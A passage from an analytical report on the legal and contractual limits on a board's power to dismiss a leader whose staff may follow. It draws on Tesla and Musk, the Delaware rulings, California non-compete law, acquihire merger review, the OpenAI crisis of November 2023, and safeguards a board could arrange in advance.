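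### When clients can follow

None of these studies measures how many people would have followed a dismissed leader. The closest evidence comes from financial advisers, whose clients can follow them to a new firm. In 2004, three large American brokerage firms agreed not to sue departing advisers who took client lists to another firm that had signed the agreement. More than 1,500 firms later joined. Gurun, Stoffman and Yonker (2021), in *Unlocking clients*, used the different joining dates to see what changed inside each firm.

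Advisers who were free to take clients with them when they left took an estimated 40% of client assets. At large firms, misconduct normally raised an adviser's chance of being fired by about 23%, but this increase effectively disappeared once the firm had joined the agreement. Misconduct then rose by about 40%, and by more at small firms, where one adviser's clients can make up a large part of the business.

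After a firm joined the agreement, the overall likelihood that its advisers would leave did not change significantly, but those who did leave were more likely to go to another firm that had signed. Firms disciplined advisers far less even without a general exodus, apparently because they knew what they would lose if they fired someone. Counting only departures would miss most of this effect.

The comparison has limits. Firms chose when to join, and small ones often seem to have joined to poach advisers, so they may have been changing in other ways at the same time. Gurun and colleagues partly addressed this problem by comparing advisers within the same branch and allowing for local trends. Clients also differ from colleagues because they can move an account without giving up a job. But the advisers' firms, like a board with a popular leader, had to choose between tolerating bad conduct and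 losing part of the business.

### Leaders who seem irreplaceable

Chief executives can be hard to dismiss even without a job offer elsewhere if everyone believes the company would be worth much less under anybody else. Hamdani and Kastiel (2023), in *Superstar CEOs and Corporate Law*, call them superstar chief executives. The term excludes leaders such as Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, who holds most of the votes and would be powerful whatever investors thought of him. A superstar could in theory lose a vote but rarely does, because directors and shareholders fear, rightly or wrongly, that the company would lose value.

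Hamdani and Kastiel doubt that appointing more independent directors, a common reform for weak boards, would do much to constrain a superstar chief executive. Directors who have no ties to the chief executive and care only about shareholders have just as much reason to avoid driving away the person they think is making shareholders rich. They may also doubt their own judgement when they disagree with someone investors regard as a genius.

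Reed Hastings owned only 1.79% of Netflix, the streaming company he co-founded and ran. Between 2013 and 2020, 25 shareholder proposals to change its governance won majority support, but Netflix consistently disregarded them. A firm that advises shareholders on voting recommended withholding support from Hastings in three elections, but each time he received many more votes for than against. Netflix agreed to reforms only in early 2022, after its share price had fallen sharply. At the software company Oracle, most shareholders voted against Larry Ellison's pay six years in a row but re-elected him to the board at each of those meetings.

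Hamdani and Kastiel also cite a study that found shareholders, especially mutual funds, are more likely to vote with management when the chief executive has won prestigious business awards. This fits their theory, but award winners tend to run successful companies, so some of those shareholders may simply have been content.

A superstar chief executive has power only while people believe in it, and that power is limited. If investors think the chief executive accounts for 5% of the company's value, they will tolerate misconduct that costs them 3% but not 8%. John Schnatter, who founded the pizza chain Papa John's, owned almost 30% of it and appeared in its advertisements. He lost his job as chief executive after his public remarks about American football's national anthem protests sent the shares down. He resigned as chairman in 2018 when reports of other misconduct came out, and the shares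 closed 11% higher that day.

If the same chief executive could also take a team worth another 10% of the company's value, shareholders would have reason to tolerate even costlier misconduct, up to 15% of that value.

A chief executive is hardest to discipline when they are both hard to replace and better off elsewhere. The company would suffer if a superstar left, but a superstar with nowhere better to go has little reason to leave. An ordinary executive with a very good offer might leave, but the board could accept the loss.

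### Elon Musk and Tesla

Hamdani and Kastiel's main example is Elon Musk, who runs the electric car maker Tesla. In 2018 he agreed a $20 million settlement with the US financial regulator over a post claiming he had secured the money to take Tesla private. He had to give up the chairmanship but remained chief executive. After buying Twitter in 2022, he borrowed Tesla engineers to work there, and the board does not seem to have stopped him. Shareholders had re-elected him as a director in 2017 and 2020 with more than 95% of the votes cast. By 2023 he owned only 13.4% of the shares.

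In a public threat on X on 15 January 2024, Musk wrote that he was uncomfortable making Tesla a leader in AI and robotics unless he had about 25% of the votes, and that he would otherwise prefer to build products outside Tesla. He added that 25% would give him influence but still allow other shareholders to overrule him.

Carrying out this threat would cost Musk less than resigning. If he resigned and Tesla lost $100 billion in value, he would lose about $13 billion. But he could keep his job and his shares while taking only new projects elsewhere. If he owned half of the other company, and a project would be worth $10 billion in either place, his share would be $5 billion there and $1.3 billion at Tesla.

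Musk already had another company, xAI, which he had founded in 2023 to develop AI models. Its work overlapped with what he said he wanted to do at Tesla. In June 2024 he confirmed that Nvidia chips ordered for Tesla had gone to his other businesses, saying that Tesla had nowhere to switch them on. Tesla's directors therefore had good reason to take his threat seriously. Dismissing him would not have stopped him from carrying it out, and would have given him more time for xAI.

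Tesla's board eventually offered Musk roughly the votes he wanted. In September 2025 it proposed a pay plan worth up to about $1 trillion in shares if Tesla reached a market value of $8.5 trillion and met a series of operating targets. Tesla reported in its proxy statement, the document sent to shareholders before a vote, that Musk had raised the possibility of pursuing other interests if he did not get assurances about his influence. The chair, Robyn Denholm, warned shareholders in a letter that he might give up his executive position if they rejected the plan.

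More than 75% of the votes cast in November supported the plan. Musk could vote his own shares, so the result somewhat overstates support among other investors. But to earn the last two of the plan's twelve instalments, he had to help prepare for his own succession, which could make a future board less dependent on him.

### How the Delaware courts treated the argument

Musk's importance to Tesla helped him with its directors and shareholders but counted against him in court. Judges in Delaware, where Tesla was incorporated until 2024, normally leave executive pay to the board, but they look much harder at a deal between a company and a shareholder who controls it. The defendants may then have to prove "entire fairness", meaning that both the bargaining process and the price were fair.

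In January 2024, two weeks after Musk's post, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick cancelled his 2018 pay plan, which could have been worth about $56 billion. Musk owned only about 22% of Tesla when the board approved the plan, but she found that he had controlled the company for that decision. She listed many times he had disregarded the board's oversight and quoted Hamdani and Kastiel's definition of a superstar (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). She also found that Tesla had wrongly told shareholders that key directors were independent.

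Tesla's side had argued that the company needed the plan to keep Musk. McCormick answered that the directors had never asked whether this was true. Musk already had a large stake that would rise in value if Tesla did well, and he had shown no intention of leaving. On this reasoning, a board cannot justify a concession by citing a departure it has no reason to expect.

Shareholders voted for the 2018 plan again later in 2024, but McCormick still declined to restore it because of flaws in the board's process and in what Tesla had told shareholders, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Superstar CEOs and the Limits of Fiduciary Law* (2025). By then, Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas. In March 2025, Delaware's legislature changed the law so that a shareholder with less than a third of the votes generally does not count as controlling the company. A superstar with Musk's stake would now be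 much harder to challenge in this way.

In December 2025 the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's 2018 pay plan, holding that cancelling it was the wrong remedy because that left him unpaid for six years of work. The court did not decide whether McCormick was right that Musk had controlled the decision, so the ruling does not settle how judges should treat a leader whom a board is afraid to lose.

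### Paying to keep someone is ordinary bargaining

Many economists would see little wrong with most of this. Companies pay valuable people more because other companies would like to hire them, and a board that loses an excellent chief executive to save money has served its shareholders badly. Taylor (2010), in *CEO Wage Dynamics*, found that chief executives capture most of the benefit of good news about their ability through higher pay, while bad news hardly lowers their pay. This pattern need not mean the board is giving in. Taylor found it consistent with a standard theory of efficient contracts, in which the company protects its executives from bad luck and matches what the market would pay them after good luck.

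Taylor's work on dismissal is compatible with the same view. Entrenchment hurts shareholders once they want to replace the chief executive, but they may have accepted it knowingly, for example by appointing a friendly board to attract someone talented. Kini and colleagues also treat non-competes as the result of a bargain. Executives who sign enforceable ones are easier to dismiss, and they get higher pay in return for that risk.

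On this view, Tesla's shareholders made a reasonable bet. The 2025 plan pays Musk in full only if the company becomes several times more valuable, and the people who would bear the cost could vote against it.

This defence is convincing when the leader asks for money, provided the board has checked that the leader might really leave, but it is weaker when the leader asks for votes. A pay rise doesn't reduce the board's power to dismiss the chief executive later, whereas each extra block of votes makes dismissal harder. Tesla's directors were trying to keep Musk partly by giving up some of their successors' power over him.

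It is also weaker when someone outside the bargain is harmed. Hamdani and Kastiel warn that shareholders who profit from a superstar are likely to tolerate conduct that harms other people, as long as it does little damage to the company's value. A charity's directors could reasonably offer a gifted chief executive more money to stay, but they would find it much harder to justify skipping safety reviews to keep them, because the reviews are there to protect the public.

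## Can the law stop a dismissed leader and staff from moving together?

Boards seem to dismiss poorly performing chief executives more readily where the law lets them keep those executives out of rival companies. OpenAI's directors could not do this in November 2023 because OpenAI is in California, where the law does not allow it. They could have brought other legal claims, but most take months, and a court is more likely to award money afterwards than to stop people from leaving.

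### Non-competes in California and elsewhere

California has refused to enforce most non-competes since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person "from engaging in a lawful profession, trade, or business of any kind". The main exceptions are for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Altman had no stake in OpenAI to sell, so these exceptions would not have applied to him.

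California tightened its ban on non-competes from January 2024. The amended text covers every employment non-compete "no matter how narrowly tailored" unless an exception applies (Counsel Stack, *California § 16600*). A new section makes these terms unenforceable wherever and whenever people signed them, and bars employers from trying to enforce them (Casemine, *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 16600.5*). Employers also had to tell current and former staff about any void non-competes in their contracts (Devitt, Costello and O'Donnell, 2024, *California Doubles Down on its Noncompete Prohibition*). These changes took effect after the OpenAI crisis, but Altman and the researchers could already have ignored a non-compete under the older text.

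Most other American states enforce non-competes of reasonable length and area, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a law firm's guide for employers. English courts take a similar approach. Florida went further in 2025 by allowing non-competes of up to four years for well-paid staff.

If OpenAI had been in one of these places and all its staff had signed one-year non-competes, the directors could have asked a judge within days for a temporary order enforcing them. But they would have needed evidence against each person who left, and some courts will not enforce a non-compete against someone the company has dismissed. The contracts would probably have been most useful before anyone went to court, because Microsoft's offer would have looked much worse to researchers who had to spend a year away from AI. Those researchers could still have refused to work for OpenAI,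 since a non-compete cannot force people to stay in their jobs.

In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a US antitrust agency, issued a rule banning nearly all non-competes nationwide. The rule would have cancelled 30 million existing contracts (Ferguson, 2025, *Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*), although companies could have kept the ones they already had with senior executives. That August, a Texas court ruled that the FTC had no authority to make such a rule. In September 2025 the FTC voted 3–1 to drop its appeals, and an appeals court closed the main case three days later, according to Gibson Dunn's *Trump FTC Abandons Non-Compete Clause Rule, Prioritizes Enforcement Actions*. How firmly a company can hold its staff therefore still depends largely on state law.

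### Duties that end with the job

SHRM, an American association for human resources staff, points out that Section 16600 does not cancel the duties employees owe a company while they still work there. Senior executives, who owe the most, may plan a new business but may not use their position to move colleagues into it. In *Bancroft-Whitney v. Glen* (1966), the president of a publishing company had secretly agreed to join a competitor and helped it recruit his staff. California's Supreme Court held that he had broken his duty to the company and that the competitor was also liable.

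This rule would not have restrained Altman, because Microsoft approached him after his dismissal. When Nadella texted him on Saturday morning, Altman no longer had the duties of an officer or director, although he still had to keep the company's secrets. A chief executive must be careful what he says to colleagues while he holds the job, but he can recruit them openly as soon as the board dismisses him.

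Managers who stayed at OpenAI ran a greater legal risk. Murati and others were still employees when they signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft, and a court might have objected if a senior manager had steered staff towards another employer. But the letter was mainly meant to change the board's mind, and the directors could hardly have sued the people who were keeping the company running.

Such lawsuits can also go badly for the company that brings them. In TCW's case against Jeffrey Gundlach, a jury found in September 2011 that he had breached his duty to the firm but awarded nothing for the breach. It also ordered TCW to pay him and his colleagues $66.7 million in wages.

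### Trade secrets

A trade secret is valuable information, such as OpenAI's methods for training its models, that a company takes reasonable steps to keep confidential. The company can sue anyone who takes or uses the information without permission, and a judge who sees good evidence of theft can act within days to forbid its use.

Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, judges may not stop a person from taking a job. They may set conditions on the employment, but only on evidence that the person is likely to misuse trade secrets, and knowing the secrets is not enough. California's courts also reject the inevitable disclosure doctrine, which lets a court bar someone from a job because they would inevitably use a former employer's secrets in it.

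Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, had unusually strong evidence when it sued Uber in February 2017. It accused its former engineer Anthony Levandowski of downloading about 14,000 files before he left. Even so, it took Waymo about three months to get an order barring him from working on Uber's laser sensors.

OpenAI's case would have been weaker than Waymo's, because Microsoft already had a licence to use much of OpenAI's technology. Microsoft also took a licence when it hired Mustafa Suleyman and most of Inflection's other staff in March 2024. It said it wanted the new staff to be able to use their know-how without risking a lawsuit, according to *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority. Microsoft had most of that protection with OpenAI before the crisis began. The directors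 could have sued only over secrets outside the licence, such as research that OpenAI had not yet shared.

### Suing the company that makes the offer

OpenAI might also have sued Microsoft for interference with contracts, which means knowingly causing someone to break one. But most American employees, presumably including OpenAI's, may resign whenever they like, so they break no contract by leaving. In such cases in California, the old employer can win only if the new one also did something unlawful, such as taking files.

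A company has a better claim when its staff have agreed to stay for a set period. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2023) describes a 2021 ruling in which a California appeal court upheld an order that stopped Netflix from soliciting Fox executives on fixed-term contracts. The court recognised the policy behind section 16600 but gave more weight to "the stability and predictability of fixed-term employment relationships". The ruling came five years after Fox sued.

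Companies will pay to avoid these disputes. Microsoft paid Inflection $620 million for the licence and another $30 million for agreeing not to sue over the hiring, according to American Action Forum, a policy institute. Inflection used the money to pay off its investors, so the $30 million may reflect what the investors wanted in return for their cooperation more than the strength of any legal claims.

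### Could Microsoft have promised not to hire?

A no-hire clause would have bound Microsoft, which could offer OpenAI's researchers both jobs and computers. Antitrust law limits such clauses because workers lose pay and opportunities when employers agree not to compete for them.

American courts treat a promise between two companies not to hire each other's staff much like price fixing if the promise doesn't support other business between them. The companies then cannot defend it as reasonable, and the Justice Department may prosecute them. In 2010 the department sued Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over promises not to approach one another's employees. Four of the six later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit by workers.

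The rules are more lenient when the promise supports a real collaboration, because a company may be unwilling to share its work with a partner that could then take its staff. Judges ask whether the promise is reasonably necessary for the collaboration and, if it is, weigh its benefits against the harm to competition.

AMN and Aya, two companies that supply hospitals with temporary nurses, have tested both kinds of restriction in court. Proskauer's *California Business & Professions Code 16600* explains that four of AMN's recruiters had to sign a confidentiality agreement to get their jobs. The agreement included a promise not to solicit AMN's other employees, and a California appeal court held that promise void in 2018. But the companies had also worked together, and Aya had promised not to solicit AMN's staff. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the western states rejected Aya's antitrust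 challenge to that promise because it was part of the collaboration.

A clause that passes the antitrust test may still fail under section 16600. Trellis' *Covenants Not to Compete in California* notes that the section covers "every contract", not just those between employers and employees. In 2007 a California appeal court refused to enforce a consulting firm's no-hire clause because it covered all the firm's staff, even those who had never worked for the client. The state's Supreme Court has since adopted a more flexible test for restrictions between businesses. A ban on soliciting the researchers who work with the partner would therefore have a better chance of being enforced than a ban on hiring anyone from the company.

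No such clause between OpenAI and Microsoft has become public. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes the partnership agreements in some detail without mentioning one, although the published version omits many of the terms. Microsoft publicly promised jobs to everyone at OpenAI, and there is no report that the directors accused it of breaking a contract. This suggests that there was no such clause, or none that its lawyers were concerned about.

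A valid no-hire clause would probably have helped the directors more than any other legal tool, because they could have used it without going to court. A call to Brad Smith on Saturday might have made Microsoft's lawyers hesitate. But the staff could still have resigned and gone to Google or Salesforce, and Altman could have started his own company with Microsoft's money unless the clause covered that too.

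### When hiring a team counts as a merger

Competition authorities can block mergers that would harm customers, and sometimes undo them. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal even if nobody has bought shares, provided the deal brings two "enterprises" under common control. An enterprise is all or part of a business's activities.

We must therefore distinguish buying a business from buying the resources to build one. A company that hires 20 engineers through job advertisements is just growing, but if it hires 20 who already work together and they continue the same project, it may have acquired part of their old employer's business.

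Microsoft told the CMA that it had only hired some of Inflection's staff. It said that each of them had chosen to resign, that it had not required a minimum number to accept its offers, and that some of their colleagues had stayed or gone elsewhere. Inflection still owned its products. Microsoft argued that hiring people from other companies was "an important aspect of a free and competitive labour market".

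Microsoft ended up with almost all of Inflection's team, its shared know-how and a licence to the technology. The CMA regarded the team as the core of the business, because AI products go out of date quickly unless people keep developing them. Inflection was left so short of expertise that Microsoft agreed to lend back some of the employees for a while. The CMA concluded that this was a merger, and that hiring the team with its know-how would have been one even without the licence.

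It nevertheless cleared the deal in September 2024 because Inflection was a weak competitor. Inflection's chatbot, Pi, accounted for a tiny share of chatbot use in Britain, and larger companies could easily have copied its best features.

By this reasoning, a move by most of OpenAI's staff to Microsoft would very likely have been a merger too, and it would have been much harder to clear because ChatGPT was far more popular than Pi. But a board can only ask the authority to investigate. The CMA can order companies to keep their businesses separate while it investigates, but it cannot send employees back to an employer they have left. Its Inflection decision came more than five months after Microsoft announced the hiring.

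### What the CMA made of November 2023

The CMA opened its inquiry into Microsoft and OpenAI on 8 December 2023, 17 days after the directors agreed to take Altman back, because it thought Microsoft might have played an important part in his return. It accepted that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI's commercial policy since 2019. It examined whether Microsoft could now control that policy, which would have counted as a merger.

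In March 2025 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft did not control OpenAI. Microsoft had a "high level" of influence, but OpenAI still made its own decisions and had found new investors and other suppliers of computing, sometimes against Microsoft's interests.

The CMA wrote that during the five days in November Microsoft was "an influential actor, rather than a driver of these events". The directors had dismissed Altman for reasons unconnected with Microsoft, and Microsoft had very little direct contact with them afterwards. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new board, but its role was "not decisive". The CMA also gave OpenAI's executives and staff, who had organised the letter, much of the credit for his return, but thought he "may not have been reinstated" without Microsoft's active support.

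The CMA's account of Microsoft's role is probably the best independent one, because the CMA read internal documents from both companies and had no stake in Musk's lawsuit. Its findings are consistent with the view that the revolt began without Microsoft's involvement but might have failed if Microsoft had stayed out.

The decision is less useful for judging whether Microsoft had too much power in 2023, because the CMA assessed who controlled OpenAI in early 2025, after Microsoft had given up some of its exclusive rights to supply computing. Influence over who runs a company for one week is also different from control of its commercial policy. Microsoft's offer could have made it impossible for the directors to keep Altman out, even if it gave Microsoft no power to choose OpenAI's products or prices.

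Microsoft could also have influenced OpenAI in a more ordinary way, by appointing a director to the charity's board. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements with OpenAI gave it that right, but it never used it, and the 2023 agreements did not include it.

### American and European regulators since then

In the United States, companies must report acquisitions above a certain value and then wait, usually 30 days, before completing them. A month's delay would have been very useful to OpenAI's directors. But according to WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026), technology companies have recently hired teams and licensed their technology without reporting these deals, which lawyers call "acquihires".

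There is no fixed rule for when such a deal becomes a merger. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said so in January 2026 and suggested that the agency might issue guidance, according to the law firm Mintz (2026). By then regulators had not undone any of these deals, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. In June Ferguson told MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, that the FTC was getting better at finding them before they closed, which matters because completed deals are hard to undo. The FTC was also studying whether its existing powers were sufficient.

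The main American test concerns the chip maker Nvidia. In December 2025 it announced a $17 billion deal to license technology from Groq, a smaller chip company, and hired Groq's founder and several other executives. The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia chose this structure to avoid antitrust review, according to Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026). It opened the inquiry soon after the announcement and had not resolved it nine months later. The department could seek fines but is unlikely to force Nvidia to undo the deal, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal*.

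The European Commission has treated a licence and a round of hiring together as a merger, although The Next Web also suggests that European Union rules may miss such deals because neither part is obviously a merger by itself. In September 2024 the Commission said that Microsoft's arrangements with Inflection amounted to a merger, but it had to drop the case. The deal was too small for EU review, and the EU's top court had just ruled that national authorities could not refer deals they had no power to review themselves. Debevoise's *EU Publishes New Draft Merger Guidelines* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the Commission published draft guidelines that include effects on the labour market among the possible harms of a merger, but these will make no difference to deals the Commission has no power to review.

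Stricter reporting rules would make it riskier for a large company to hire a laboratory's whole staff over a weekend. They would help a board mainly by delaying the move, and the authorities would apply them to protect competition, whether or not the board had been right to dismiss its chief executive.

### The case for letting people leave

Many people think the law should not help boards hold on to staff. When the FTC issued its ban on non-competes in 2024, it argued that they "keep wages low, suppress new ideas and rob the American economy of dynamism", as quoted in Brightmine's *Federal Noncompete Rule Is Dead But FTC Continues Enforcement*. Employees who can leave can ask for better pay, and they can try a good idea elsewhere if their employer rejects it. Rebecca Slaughter, the commissioner who had supported the ban from the start and voted against abandoning it, wrote that the evidence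 had clearly shown non-competes to be a barrier to workers' mobility.

Silicon Valley owes some of its early growth to a team move. In 1957 eight scientists and engineers who were unhappy with their boss, the physicist William Shockley, left his laboratory together to found Fairchild Semiconductor with another company's money. Former Fairchild employees later started Intel and many other firms. A law that stopped the eight from leaving would have protected Shockley's authority but considerably harmed others.

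Free movement also matters for safety. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". He joined Anthropic within two weeks. Under an enforceable one-year non-compete, he would have had to either stay at a company whose priorities he distrusted or give up his work for a year, and some people facing that choice would stay and keep quiet.

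This freedom also has drawbacks. When American brokerage firms let departing advisers take their clients with them, the firms became more tolerant of misconduct. OpenAI's staff were as free to leave over a safety concern as to follow a chief executive the directors did not trust, and a court cannot easily block one kind of departure without blocking the other.

The argument for free movement is strongest against non-competes, which can shut a person out of an entire industry. A no-hire clause rules out only one employer, so researchers with safety concerns could still go to any of the others. But employees do not sign the clause, may never hear of it, and usually get no extra pay for it. In 2023, such a clause would have stopped OpenAI's staff from moving to Microsoft, the one employer that already had a licence to the models they had built.

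## What could a company arrange before it needs to dismiss its leader?

Courts and regulators are too slow to help a board much in the first week after a dismissal. Arrangements made in calmer years could help more, because partners, staff and the chief executive all still want something from the company at that point. A useful arrangement has to lower the share of people who follow the leader out, limit what those people can do elsewhere, or help the company run well without them.

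### Terms for partners

A developer's agreement with its main partner could suspend some of the partner's rights for a year if the partner hired a dismissed chief executive and more than ten colleagues. The partner would still be free to hire them, although a court might treat the term as a no-hire clause anyway. The term would mainly limit what the departing team could do elsewhere, and it might persuade some people to stay.

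Much depends on which rights the partner would lose. Microsoft would have been very unlikely to risk its whole licence, because it had built OpenAI's models into Windows and Office. A narrower term could let those products keep using the models but bar the hired team from using the developer's models, code and data, and from taking over computers meant for the developer. Microsoft could then still have hired Altman's researchers in 2023, but they would have had to start without GPT-4 and wait for other computers.

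The partner could avoid this by funding a start-up instead of hiring, as Nadella was reportedly willing to do, so the contract would have to cover funding too. The suspension of licence rights should probably also be automatic, because a board that has just lost half its researchers needs its supplier's goodwill and might not risk a dispute.

Partners may refuse a term that suspends their access to the technology in a crisis, because they pay partly for that access and the agreement would be worth less to them. To get the term, the developer would have to accept less money or give up something else. No such term seems to have become public at any AI company.

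Large partners have accepted other limits on their influence. Anthropic's strategic business partners mainly hold shares without votes, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. *Adding it Up* (2026), by the financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, reports that ownership is also capped, at 12% for Amazon and 14.99% for Google. But each investor can waive its own cap (Zinner, *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, 2026), so the caps may suit the investors as much as Anthropic.

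Amazon valued its holding in Anthropic at $238.7 billion in the autumn of 2026. It would lose a great deal if Anthropic's researchers went to Google, so it might accept a limit on hiring them if Google accepted the same one. Antitrust authorities might object, since Amazon and Google compete for the same people.

### More than one supplier of computing

In the earlier calculation, a supplier that withheld extra computing cut the company's value under a new leader from 100 to 80, and the share of staff the board could accept losing from 30% to 12.5%. If four suppliers each provided a quarter of that extra computing and one withheld its part, the value would fall only to 95 and the acceptable loss of staff to about 26%.

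Anthropic buys computing from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's SpaceX. This requires software that can divide work among several makers' chips. Anthropic says the software took "years of significant investment to build" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic is also setting up its own data centres, with equipment leased for $125.2 billion over five years.

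The contracts also commit Anthropic to spending at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, about $114.5 billion with Google and $110 billion with Amazon by various dates in the 2030s, "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic can end these agreements only if the supplier seriously breaks them. If a dismissal drove away many researchers and then customers, Anthropic would owe the same minimum payments out of a smaller income. Either side can cancel the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice from early 2027, so Anthropic could cut its costs in a crisis but might also lose SpaceX as a supplier.

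Some suppliers also lend or invest. Zinner describes up to $20 billion in further financing from Google, which depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, and $15 billion from Amazon, which comes as new computing capacity arrives. Zinner mentions no condition about who runs the company, but a dismissal that drove away customers could delay Google's money. Anthropic has about $131 billion on hand, according to the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, so it could wait longer for that money than OpenAI could have in 2023.

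A company with several suppliers can still depend on them. Anthropic calls its relationship with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "multifaceted and complex", in a passage that Forlini quotes. All three sell it computing, own part of it, buy its models and compete with it, and Anthropic warns investors that they could "prioritize their own compute needs". Any of them could also offer a departing team jobs and computers, so a second or third supplier may give staff more places to go, even though it protects those who stay.

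### Shares that keep their value

OpenAI's staff had an urgent reason to want Altman back in 2023, because Thrive Capital could still withdraw from buying their shares. Before announcing such a sale, a company could require investors to commit in writing to buy even if the chief executive changes. Fewer employees would then leave or sign a letter threatening to. Investors would presumably pay less if they might have to buy during a crisis.

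The company could also guarantee a price itself. Suppose employees own shares worth $10 billion and the company promises to buy them at 80% of that value for six months after a dismissal. If the share price halves and employees sell all their shares, the company pays $8 billion for shares worth $5 billion. The promise then costs it $3 billion just when its investors are nervous. If the company seems to be failing, employees may also doubt that it can pay.

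A stock market listing is another way to prevent one investor from blocking employees' share sales. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Employees of a listed company can usually sell their shares to anyone after a waiting period, although the price may drop when a popular leader leaves. The drawback for the board is that employees who have already sold their shares lose less by resigning.

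### A successor and directors whom the staff know

TCW had a replacement team ready when it dismissed Jeffrey Gundlach, but OpenAI's directors had not found out whether Murati, their interim chief executive, would defend their decision. She told a conference in June 2026 that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report of the event. An interim chief executive with that belief will try to reverse the dismissal.

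Before deciding on any dismissal, directors can ask a deputy in general terms whether he or she would run the company for six months if the board dismissed the chief executive for misleading it. They can ask every year so that the question does not reveal a plan.

A company could start by choosing a possible successor. When Jensen Huang resigned from the chip maker Nvidia on 12 November 2026, its finance chief, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive, according to *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business magazine 中国企业家杂志. A finance chief can reassure investors and suppliers, but an AI laboratory also needs someone its researchers will work for. A good successor reduces the disruption and may persuade some people to stay. But the chief executive may see that person as a rival and keep them away from important work.

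Directors who regularly talk to senior researchers without the chief executive present are more likely to guess correctly who would leave. The researchers would also have some reason to trust the directors in a dispute. OpenAI's charity now has a contractual right to call on the company's employees for help with its mission, under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI about its restructuring. If the charity and the company disagree about what the charity reasonably needs, the charity's board decides. The clause covers services rather than oversight, but directors could use it to get to know employees.

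These relationships take time that directors with other jobs may not have. They can also make directors reluctant to act against managers they have come to like.

### An agreed way to explain a dismissal

A chief executive's contract could specify what the board may tell staff after a dismissal. It might allow the board to issue a one-page statement of reasons the same day, let the chief executive attach a reply, and name an outside lawyer to check both against the evidence. The board would have to prepare its case before voting, which OpenAI's directors did not do well in 2023.

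Explaining the dismissal reduces the number of people who leave out of anger or confusion, and it gives partners some reason to wait. The main drawback is legal risk, since a dismissed leader may sue over accusations that turn out to be wrong. Good candidates might also refuse a contract term that provides for an explanation, or ask for more pay.

The statement could still fail if it is too bland. Thinking Machines Lab's brief announcement about Barret Zoph did not prevent conflicting accounts of why he had left. A detailed statement could expose whoever complained, so the board would need to find documents or witnesses it could safely cite, which may take weeks.

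### How the measures combine

The directors in the earlier example value their company at 60 under the old leader and 100 under a new one. If they expect 40% of its capability to leave for a company they distrust, and the disruption to reduce their company's value by 10, dismissal is worth 30 to them. That is less than 60, so they keep the leader.

The effects in the table below are invented. The partner agreement stops the capability that leaves from doing harm, so the value of that capability to the board rises from −50 to 0. Protected shares retain a tenth of the company's capability. A prepared successor with a good explanation retains another tenth and halves the loss from disruption.

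| Measures in place | Share that leaves | Value of dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 30 |
| Partner agreement | 40% | 50 |
| Protected shares | 30% | 45 |
| Successor and explanation | 30% | 50 |
| Partner agreement, successor and explanation | 30% | 65 |
| All of them | 20% | 75 |

The partner agreement and a prepared successor together get these directors above 60, which no single measure does. Each adds 20 alone, but together they add only 35 because where people go matters less when fewer leave. A board that can't get terms from its partners should therefore put more work into preparing a successor and its explanation, which need nobody else's consent except perhaps the chief executive's.

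### Sanctions short of dismissal

A board may not need to dismiss the chief executive if it can limit their powers instead. For example, it could require board approval for contracts with the main partner, or take away the chief executive's say over new directors.

Fewer staff leave over such steps because they keep their leader and their projects. A dismissal also gives hundreds of people a reason to decide on the same weekend whether to leave. Staff are unlikely to petition against a new rule about who signs contracts.

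The leader's outside option still limits how much power a board can remove without losing the leader. In the earlier bargaining example, an executive had a job worth 50 and an alternative worth 30. The executive stays if the board removes powers worth 10, because the job is still worth 40, but leaves if it removes powers worth 25. If another company raises its offer to 45, the executive leaves even after the smaller cut.

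The threat of a smaller sanction is more believable than the threat of dismissal because the board can bear the consequences of carrying it out. Smaller sanctions do not frighten the leader more than dismissal would, and they work best against misconduct that brings the leader only a modest benefit.

Removing powers step by step also warns the leader. Someone who loses a few powers can use the months before a dismissal to get a firm offer from a partner, win over colleagues and try to replace hostile directors. OpenAI's directors feared this kind of response when they planned Altman's dismissal in secret. A board that wants to move gradually should probably first remove the powers most useful for retaliation, especially any influence over who sits on the board.

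Suspension during an inquiry is a stronger measure. It lets the chief executive answer the accusations, which Altman could not do, and gives staff less reason to resign before they know the result. It also has a legal advantage over dismissal, because a suspended executive normally still has an officer's duties and so cannot freely recruit colleagues for a competitor.

But a long inquiry leaves the company without clear leadership and gives rivals time to turn vague promises into contracts. The executive's contract may also let them resign with severance pay if they are suspended. Market Basket got through a suspension of more than three months in 2025, but fewer employers compete for supermarket staff than for AI researchers. For an AI developer, two or three weeks might be a sensible limit, so the board would have to gather most of the evidence beforehand.

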